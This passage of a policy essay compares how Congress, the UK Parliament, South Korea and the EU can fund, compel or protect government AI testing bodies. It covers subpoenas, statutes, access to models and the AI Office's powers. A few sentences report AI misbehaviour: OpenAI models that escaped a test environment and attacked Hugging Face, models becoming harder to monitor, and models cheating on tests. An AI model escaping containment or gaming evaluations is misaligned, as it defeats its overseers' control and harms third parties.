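That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. The chairs could then subpoena Lutnick for answers to the same questions, but enforcing a subpoena against an unwilling official is slow. A chamber can hold him in contempt and refer the case for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it doesn't when an official withholds documents because the president has claimed executive privilege. Congress can also arrest people itself, a power it last used in the 1930s.

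The remaining way to enforce a subpoena is a civil suit, which can take years. In 2011 a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department records about a failed operation against gun smugglers. The House sued in 2012 and settled in 2019. A report on a frontier model would be out of date after a delay that long. Senate committees are in an even weaker position, because the statute that lets the Senate sue over subpoenas excludes most cases against executive officials.

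Congressional committees might have more success seeking the Center's findings from people outside the government. The Center gives developers feedback on their models, so OpenAI or Anthropic presumably has copies of its findings. A private company can't claim executive privilege on its own behalf, and it has more to lose from a public fight with Congress than a cabinet secretary does. Burns and Fall could also testify as private citizens, though the administration might try to limit what they say about internal discussions.

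Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who would normally become chair in January, has begun some preparation. On November 12, she told agencies, companies and individuals tied to the committee's oversight to preserve all their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The committee oversees NIST, so it is the natural place for a hearing on the halted reports.

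The Center will have to compete for lawmakers' attention. Sen. Ed Markey predicted that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print its subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. They list subjects that lawmakers have promised to oversee, including AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and ties between the White House and industry, but the list doesn't name the Center. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, hasn't ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. House members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to investigate incidents and inform Congress, but it has no subpoena power.

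The new majority could also apply pressure by withholding part of the secretary's office budget until reports arrive, though the president would have to sign the bill. Senators can delay nominations without his signature. A single senator can place a hold on a nominee by refusing the unanimous consent that speeds up confirmation. Holds lost much of their force in 2025, when Republicans changed Senate procedure so that it could confirm many lower-level nominees in one vote, but a majority can still decline to schedule a vote.

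The Senate can use its confirmation vote as leverage over the national cyber director, but not over the Center's director, who doesn't need its approval. As of November, Cairncross, the national cyber director who reportedly gave the order to stop publishing, was leaving. If the nomination to replace him is still pending in January, senators could ask the nominee, before voting, to promise to lift the order. The president could respond by leaving an acting official in the job, normally for up to 210 days, and a nominee who made the promise could break it once confirmed.

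## Britain and other parliamentary systems

Congressional Democrats can use subpoenas against the administration from January 2027 because they will control Congress while a Republican is still president. Parliamentary systems seldom produce that split. A British prime minister needs the confidence of the House of Commons and has to resign or call an election if he loses it. So the party that runs the departments usually also controls the chamber that would have to give them orders. If ministers don't want an AI evaluation body to have a statute, Parliament normally won't pass one.

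### Money and time

Congress gave NIST's manufacturing program $175 million after the administration had requested no money for it. The House of Commons couldn't do that, because under a rule from the early eighteenth century it considers new spending only if the Crown, in practice a minister, recommends it. Each year the government presents estimates of what its departments need. Members of Parliament (MPs) can't raise an estimate. They can reduce one but almost never do, and the last time seems to have been in 1919, when they refused to pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

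An approved estimate also sets only an upper limit on spending. Britain has no equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act, so a department can legally spend less than Parliament voted.

A bill that costs money needs a separate motion, called a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. In December 2017 the Commons approved in principle a bill on constituency boundaries by Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, but the government then declined to propose the money resolution. Over the following months the bill's committee met repeatedly and could do little except adjourn. A backbencher's bill to give an evaluation body duties and a budget could stall in the same way.

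Ministers control most of the Commons' time too. MPs outside the government get 13 Fridays a session for their own bills. In September 2026 one of them, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to seriously damage British security by displacing or neutralizing human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). The government would not back the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The first debate was scheduled for November 13, but the bill was unlikely to go much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

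The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, gives ministers more trouble. In 2025 it repeatedly amended a government data bill to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and the Commons removed the amendments each time. The Lords eventually gave way, winning only a requirement in the final act that the government publish an economic assessment and a report on the subject.

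Parliament has occasionally forced a law on an unwilling government. In September 2019, when Boris Johnson had no majority, MPs took over the Commons timetable and passed an act requiring him to ask the European Union to delay Britain's departure if Parliament had not approved either a deal or leaving without one by October 19. The act included the text of the letter he had to send. Johnson sent it unsigned, along with a second letter arguing against a delay, and the EU granted the delay anyway. This was about as firm as a legal duty can be, because the act specified the sender, the wording and the deadline. A duty to test AI models would be much looser, and MPs would need a minister's cooperation to pay for it.

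### The AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. It has never had a statutory basis. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's "essential remit" of serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and that its work did not focus on free speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025, a website that republishes parliamentary records). Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American office's name four months later, and neither change required a vote.

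The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on July 22, also announced an AI taskforce in the prime minister's office.

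The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, which its supporters might welcome, but reorganizing a technical office can drive staff away. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the science department had only just recovered from its previous reorganization. A prime minister who wants the institute to succeed can therefore still weaken it by accident, and no law requires him to ask Parliament before reorganizing it.

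The government appoints the AI Security Institute's director, and Parliament has no vote. The institute's website named Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in June 2026. By September Henry de Zoete was director. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 limits ministers by generally requiring the civil service to choose its staff on merit through open competition, though it allows exceptions. A minister can't normally pick or dismiss an ordinary official as freely as the American commerce secretary can replace the Center's director. The institute itself has no protection, but the director's post has some if the director is an ordinary civil servant.

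The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams. It publishes research papers, blog posts, a report on trends in frontier AI and the code of its main testing tool, Inspect. Its research suggests that cheating by models on tests could become harder to detect as models improve. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in a couple of months, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief. No law requires the institute to publish the results.

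The institute's advice to ministers can also stay private. On November 30, 2026, Burnham read the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees, parts of a letter he had received from the institute. The institute had told him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," though it was highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* adds that he asked the institute to publish the letter. The public saw this warning because the prime minister chose to disclose it, and another prime minister could have kept it private.

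Parliamentary committees can question the institute directly. It appeared before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on October 13, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four large developers, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But under long-standing government guidance, civil servants testify to committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction, so the institute's director can explain a test result to MPs but isn't supposed to tell them that his minister is wrong about it.

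### Access to models

The institute depends on developers to let it test their unreleased models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models, despite what companies had agreed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports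 that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

De Zoete acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official told Politico that the policy of reviewing models first applied to "every new frontier model." Both accounts can be true if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra before the institute received it.

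The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (quoted in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). So the institute lost access to some American models and regained it within weeks, without any change in British law.

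Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give a developer a reason to resist a request from Washington to withhold access, but also a reason to release its model in Britain late or not at all. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It also concedes that most of the developers are American or Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British access law would probably work best when the American government did not object.

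### How much larger the British institute is

Published comparisons put the British institute's funding at roughly six to ten times the American Center's. The estimates vary mostly because they include different money in the American total.

The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year (April to March), or about $88 million at the summer 2026 exchange rate. In July 2026, Transformer put this at "almost six times" the Center's funding, which it counted as about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan to the $10 million appropriation. Without the loan, the ratio is nearly nine, or about eight at the early 2025 exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound.

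The figure of ten comes from an American trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association. In a February 2026 statement, reproduced in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) from Senator Young's office, the association claimed that the British institute had "10x more staff and 10x more funding" but gave no underlying numbers. Ten is a generous rounding of the ninefold difference in funding, but it is too far from Transformer's staff figure of "more than three times" for rounding to explain. The association and Transformer may have counted staff differently, for instance by including or leaving out contractors and policy staff.

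These ratios are also a poor guide to how much testing each country pays for. The British institute puts some of its effort into research grants, and it has priority access to public computing that presumably isn't part of the £66 million. In the United States, the National Security Agency has its own role in testing frontier models and doesn't publish a budget for it.

### The missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would make voluntary testing agreements binding and place the institute at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said the government was already drafting the bill. In evidence published on the UK Parliament website, a witness complained that the consultation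 had slipped and that the bill was expected to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's."

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no frontier AI bill either. Ministers didn't introduce a bill, so MPs had nothing to amend or vote down.

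A week after that update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee has members from both chambers, and its chair, Alex Sobel, had just introduced the superintelligence bill. The report's case rests mainly on discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI, so a bill that followed it closely might do more about automated hiring decisions than about cyberattacks. The government had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). That deadline is a convention, and ministers can meet it by rejecting the recommendations.

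The government became slightly more open to legislation in October, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and the government began looking at ways to strengthen a cybersecurity bill already in the House of Lords. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She was right about the announcement, but an existing government bill is the easiest place to add such an obligation because it already has time in both chambers.

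The business committee's report of November 18 went further on frontier models than the human rights committee did. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would keep supplying technical evidence. The committee may not be best placed to follow this up, because its formal job is to examine the business department and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The committee can still question Narayan, who works for both departments, but the July reorganization made it less clear who in Parliament is responsible for overseeing the institute.

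Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, belong to the governing party. Pressure from its own MPs is a more realistic threat to a British government than losing a vote to the opposition, because a prime minister needs those MPs' votes to pass his other legislation. On November 30 Burnham told the committee chairs that AI was at a "tipping point." He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Neither LBC nor Downing Street mentioned a bill in its account of his appearance.

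### When ministers don't use an act

Even if Parliament passed an act for the institute, ministers might never bring it into force, because many British acts leave the starting date to a minister. Parliament passed an act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, but no government has brought it into force.

In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered how far ministers can take this in a case that the Fire Brigades Union and other unions had brought against the home secretary, Michael Howard. Since 1964 the government had compensated victims of violent crime under a scheme with no statutory basis. In 1988 Parliament wrote the scheme into law, with payments based on what a court would award in damages. The relevant sections were to take effect "on such day as the Secretary of State may" appoint. Five years later no minister had done so. Howard's department announced that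 it never would, and in 1994 he used the government's inherent powers to introduce a cheaper scheme with fixed payments for each type of injury. The unions sued because their members were often victims of violence at work.

The judges rejected the unions' request to make Howard bring the 1988 sections into force. Parliament had left the date to him, and a court that set one would be taking over his decision. But by three votes to two they ruled that he had acted unlawfully by deciding never to start the sections and using his own powers to set up a scheme that conflicted with them. As long as the sections remained on the statute book, he had to keep considering whether to bring them into force. The two dissenting judges thought that Parliament, not the courts, should deal with a minister who ignored its wishes.

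The unions' victory over Howard was brief. It forced the government to ask Parliament for a new law, but the government had the votes to pass one. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995 replaced the unused sections and allowed payments by tariff.

The ruling would help an evaluation body in one situation. Suppose Parliament passed an act requiring the institute to test frontier models and publish the results, but let a minister choose the starting date. A court wouldn't order him to choose one. It might stop him if he announced that he never would and set up a secret testing office to do the work instead, but he would probably be safe if he merely said he was still thinking about it. Parliament could avoid the problem by writing the starting date into the act, as it often does.

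British plaintiffs would at least find it easier to establish standing than the American researchers and developers who might sue over the Center. British courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges have often accepted that campaign groups have one.

### South Korea's act

South Korea has gone further than Britain by giving an AI safety institute a place in statute, through the AI Basic Act. It has a presidential system rather than a parliamentary one, so voters elect the president separately, and the opposition can control the National Assembly. The Assembly passed the act on December 26, 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, but the act was not part of the impeachment dispute and hardly anyone voted against it. It took effect on January 22, 2026.

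The act permits an institute but does not require one. Under Article 12, the minister of science "may operate" an AI safety institute to analyze risks, develop evaluation methods and cooperate with other countries. The government may also contribute to its costs within the limits of the budget. Article 7, by contrast, establishes a national AI committee under the president, so the Assembly evidently knew how to create a body by statute.

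The act recognized an office that already existed. The institute had opened in November 2024, a month before the vote, inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The act gives the ministry clear legal authority to run the institute, and officials can cite it when they ask for money. But a science minister who closed the institute would not violate Article 12.

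The act's firm duties fall on companies. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing must assess and reduce the risks and send the results to the minister. A later decree set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which only the largest models exceed. If the minister suspects a violation, he can demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

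The minister holds these powers, so the institute can examine a company's submissions only if the minister passes them on. A minister who disliked the institute could enforce the act against companies and still give the institute no work. The Assembly would also have trouble increasing the institute's funding, because South Korea's constitution, like the Commons' rules, forbids legislators to increase spending without the government's consent.

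### Six national institutes

The table compares Britain and South Korea with four other countries. Several budget figures date from when governments announced the institutes, so current spending may differ.

| Country | Legal basis | Host | Source and length of funding | Latest budget figure | Who appoints the head | Power to demand access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
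| Britain | Government decision | Cabinet Office | Host's budget, which Parliament votes yearly | £66 million a year | The government | None | The institute and its ministers |
| Canada | Government decision | Federal innovation department | Federal budget of 2024, for five years | C$50 million in total | The department | None | The department; academics it funds publish their own work |
| Japan | Government decision; the host has a statute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Through the host | No separate long-term sum | The host agency | None | The host and several ministries |
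| South Korea | AI Basic Act, which permits it | State-funded research institute | Government contributions through the host | No sum in the act | The host and the science ministry | None; the minister can demand documents | The institute and the ministry |
| Singapore | Government designation of an existing center | Nanyang Technological University | Government research grant, announced in 2022 | S$50 million for the whole center | The university | None | The university and its government funders |
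| Australia | Government decision | Federal industry department | Government commitment, announced in 2025 | A$29.9 million in total | The department | None | The department |

None of the six can compel a company to hand over a model. Canada's broad AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, two months after the country's institute opened. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties and doesn't establish the institute.

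Singapore's testers are the furthest removed from ministers, because they work at a university. They may be less independent than this suggests, since the government funds their center and chose it for the role. Canada's budget covers five years, longer than an American appropriation, but it averages about C$10 million a year, which is less than the Center gets, and a later government could change it.

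### Political will and legal form

Britain's institute, the most successful of its kind, seems to show that a government's willingness matters more than a statute. Neither it nor the American Center was set up by statute, though many people in Washington want to codify the Center. The British institute still has several times the Center's money and, in Transformer's view, more influence across government. It has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties.

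That reading has not been fully tested, because no British prime minister has yet been hostile to the institute. A statute matters most when a government turns against an office, and we can't tell from two bodies without statutes how much one would help. The reading would be weaker if a future prime minister cut or silenced the institute while comparable bodies with statutes carried on, and stronger if those bodies did no better. The American record so far is discouraging for statutes, since CISA has one and still lost over a quarter of its staff in 2025.

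Two British health bodies offer a rough test of how much a statute protects an agency. Public Health England was part of the health department and had no statute of its own. The health secretary announced in August 2020, during the pandemic, that he would abolish it, and it closed the next year without an act of Parliament. NHS England, which runs much of the health service, is a statutory body. When the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England too, it needed an act of Parliament to do so, and a year later the body still existed. A government with a majority can still abolish a statutory body, but the statute gives the body's defenders time and a public vote in Parliament to contest. Defenders of the AI Security Institute would have neither, because it has no statute.

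The events of September 2026 count against the reading for a different reason. The British government wanted the testing to go ahead and was paying for it, but the institute still lost access to some models at another government's request. British political will did not prevent this, though a statute might not have either.

Britain may also have reasons to support its institute whoever is prime minister. The United States has most of the leading developers and several security agencies that can examine their models. Britain has fewer ways to influence frontier AI, and the institute's expertise is one of the few things Britain can offer other governments, as Burnham did in November. A prime minister who cared little about AI risk might keep the institute for that reason alone, but would have less reason to let it publish findings that embarrassed the American companies it depends on.

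## The European Union's duty to designate authorities

A British prime minister could close the AI Security Institute without breaking any law. Governments in the European Union have less freedom, because the EU's AI Act requires all 27 of them to name authorities to supervise AI. If a government doesn't, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to court. The Commission also has its own duties under the act, including some that concern testing the most capable models, but these duties are much harder to enforce.

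### What Article 70 requires

The AI Act requires each member state to appoint at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organizations that certify risky AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 70*. Each state must also appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which can inspect AI systems on sale, demand their source code and impose penalties. A government can give the work to an existing office. Latvia chose its consumer protection agency and Italy its cybersecurity agency, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

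Article 70 requires a state to name its authorities, give them adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and let them work independently and without bias. But it doesn't specify how much money is adequate, so it would be harder to bring a case against a government that underfunded its authority than against one that never named an authority.

These national authorities mostly deal with AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models behind those products, so a missing authority in Austria doesn't prevent anyone from testing a frontier model. Article 70 matters here as a test of whether an outside enforcer can make a slow government set up a public body.

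### How many governments complied

Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2, 2025. A week earlier, the academic survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule. Many had not announced a choice or had not yet put it into law. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* counted only seven states that had appointed a regulator by the deadline: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain.

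Even seven may be too many, because in April 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still marked the choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption. The list then had only eight entries, the same number the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted in March. Some states may have chosen an authority that the Commission had not yet listed.

The latest count, from November 9, 2026, appears in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on Politico's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority. Ten others had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. So 15 months after the deadline, 11 states had fully complied with the duty to designate.

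Lack of money is one explanation for the delays. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said before the deadline that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI experts to better-paying companies, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. Procedure also slowed some governments. Germany needed a national law to name its authorities, and its working draft was dated September 11, 2025, more than five weeks after the deadline, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

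The Commission may have contributed to the delay. In an open letter that September, 31 digital rights groups argued that the Commission's unresponsiveness had made governments hesitate, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. In June, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had not ruled out postponing parts of the act. A finance ministry could reasonably wait before paying inspectors to enforce rules that might be postponed. The EU later postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

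Hungary may have had another motive. In 2025 it passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts think the AI Act prohibits. An independent authority might have objected, though there is no evidence that this is why Hungary didn't name one.

### From a letter to a fine

The Commission enforces EU law against member states in three stages, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts monthly infringements package*. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply. It can then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

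If the Commission wins, the Court declares that the state has broken EU law. The state must then comply, but it normally pays nothing. If it still does not comply, the Commission has to warn it again and bring a second case. The Court can then impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both.

Enforcing EU law against an unwilling government can take most of a decade. The Commission sent Hungary a formal notice about its asylum rules in December 2015 and won its case at the Court of Justice in December 2020. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funding. No American court or auditor has comparable power over a commerce secretary.

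Most governments give in long before that. On November 19, 2026, the Commission closed 55 cases because the states involved had fixed the problems, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026).

Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission ask for a fine in its first case when a state has failed to report how it has written an EU directive into national law. A directive sets goals and leaves each state to pass its own legislation to meet them. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so the Commission would need two judgments before a fine, even against a state like Germany that had to pass a national law to comply.

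The Commission also tends to act faster on directives. It opened cases against 17 states over work and residence permits and 23 over environmental crime about two months after a deadline of May 21, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action*.

The Commission has been uneven in enforcing regulations that require states to name authorities. The EU's Deforestation Regulation set a deadline of December 30, 2023, but the Commission didn't send its letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland until November 2026. At that pace, the first letters about the AI Act would go out in mid-2028. But the Commission can move quickly on a missing authority if it wants to. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulation on online platforms, it sent its first letters two months after the February 2024 deadline and referred five states to the Court in May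 2025.

The Commission apparently hasn't opened a case over Article 70. In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), wrote to ask it to start proceedings, which suggests that none were under way. The Commission publicizes only its key decisions each month, so a letter from it opening a case since then could have gone unnoticed.

Lagodinsky can't make the Commission open an infringement case. The Court of Justice held in *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) that the Commission has discretion over whether to open one, so a private party can't sue it for declining. One member state may sue another, but governments rarely do, and 16 of the 27 could face the same complaint.

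### The Commission's AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, a few months before the AI Act became law. The act gave the Commission the exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models and required it to entrust that work to the office. The office therefore has a firmer legal basis than Britain's institute or the American Center. But the powers belong to the Commission, and the office is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal status.

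The act requires national authorities to be independent, but it doesn't protect the AI Office from the commissioners above it, who also have to think about trade. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A commissioner deciding whether to fine OpenAI would have to weigh the risk of new tariffs.

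The office has no protected budget. When it was founded, the Commission planned to spend about €46.5 million on it, using money moved from existing programs. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, jointly decide the Commission's budget each year, so they could give the office more. They could also hold some of the Commission's money in reserve until the Commission met a condition.

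The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), compared with more than 100 technical staff at Britain's institute. A few days later, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7). The evaluation unit would have doubled if they had all joined it, but in late September the New York Times still put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may have gone elsewhere in the office, or the Associated Press may have counted the existing team as new.

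The office has legal powers that the American and British bodies lack. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or punish them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

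It is less clear whether the office can test a model before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web, reports that it can. But the New York Times, as summarized by Uuk, points out that the act generally exempts testing done before release. It was therefore unclear whether the act covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use might also avoid evaluation altogether.

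The Commission first used its new powers on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One set asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name its recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

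In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three nonprofits, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders that month to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission had not announced an evaluation by then. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, although three months is a short time for a legal investigation.

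### Suing the Commission for inaction

Article 265 of the same treaty lets a member state, the Parliament or the Council sue the Commission for failing to act. Unlike an American plaintiff, none of them has to show that the failure harmed it. Companies and citizens can sue too, but only if the Commission failed to adopt a measure that concerned them directly, so a researcher who wanted to see an evaluation would probably have no case.

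Before suing, the plaintiff must formally call on the Commission to act. The Commission then has two months to take a position. If it doesn't, the plaintiff has another two months to go to court. A clear refusal counts as a position, so the plaintiff must challenge it in a different kind of case.

The best example is *Sweden v Commission* (2015), about chemicals that interfere with human hormones. A 2012 regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, generally barred substances with this effect. To apply the ban, regulators needed scientific criteria to identify these substances, and the regulation said the Commission "shall" adopt the criteria by December 13, 2013.

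The Commission missed the deadline. Scientists disagreed about the criteria and industry worried about the cost, so the Commission decided to study the economic impact before choosing the criteria. Sweden sued in July 2014, and Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, the Parliament and the Council supported its case.

On December 16, 2015, the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, ruled for Sweden. It found that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty to act by a fixed date. The regulation didn't require an impact study, so the study couldn't excuse the delay.

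The General Court took 17 months to decide the case. The Commission did not appeal, but it took another 21 months to adopt the criteria. It presented a draft in June 2016 and adopted the final version in September 2017, almost four years after the deadline. The criteria took effect in June 2018.

Sweden also had no control over the content of the criteria. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone researchers, complained that they required so much evidence that few chemicals would meet them. When governments voted in July 2017 on nearly identical criteria for pesticides, Sweden voted against them.

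### What a judgment could do for model testing

A suit to make the Commission evaluate a particular model would almost certainly fail under the current act, because the act provides only that the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations. The act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission "may" act on the alert but doesn't have to.

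Some of the Commission's other duties are firmer. It must publish a list of the models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, and it must adopt detailed rules for how evaluations work. The act sets no deadline for either duty, so a court would have to decide how much delay was reasonable. If the Commission neglected either one for long enough, a member state could probably win a judgment, but that judgment would not get a model tested.

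A broad duty to supervise AI would be hard to enforce. In 1985 the Parliament won part of a case against the Council, which had failed for years to create the common transport policy that the EU's founding treaty required. The Court of Justice found that the Council had to let companies offer transport services across borders, because the treaty defined that duty precisely. The Court did not rule against the Council for lacking an overall policy, because it couldn't tell which measures the Council should have taken.

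The EU could change "may" to "shall" and require the office to evaluate each systemic-risk model within, say, 90 days of its release. A member state could then sue over a missed evaluation with a strong case. But at the speed of the Swedish case, the judgment would come about a year and a half after the suit, by which time the developer would have replaced the model. The ruling would still be useful for later models, because the Commission would know that a staff shortage or a wish for further study was unlikely to excuse a missed evaluation.

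The judges could only declare that the Commission had broken the law. They couldn't set a new deadline or choose the tests, and they couldn't fine the Commission as they can fine a member state. The treaty obliges the Commission to comply with the judgment, and it generally does, but it could comply by running a brief and undemanding test. The act doesn't require it to publish the results.

Amending the act would also need the Commission's help. The Parliament and the Council can ask for a bill, but in general only the Commission can propose one, which they can then rewrite. In 2026 the Commission proposed amendments mainly to simplify the act, and the Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They could add a duty to evaluate models in the same way the next time the Commission proposes amendments. But the Commission can withdraw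 a proposal before they adopt it, if it can justify doing so, and it might if they tried to constrain its own AI Office too much.

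## Designs that depend less on executive goodwill

Members of Congress can introduce their own bills, whereas members of the European Parliament generally have to wait for the Commission to propose a law about its own AI Office. Congress could change which department runs the Center, where its money comes from or whom it works for, instead of giving the commerce secretary another duty that the secretary might neglect.

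### Another home

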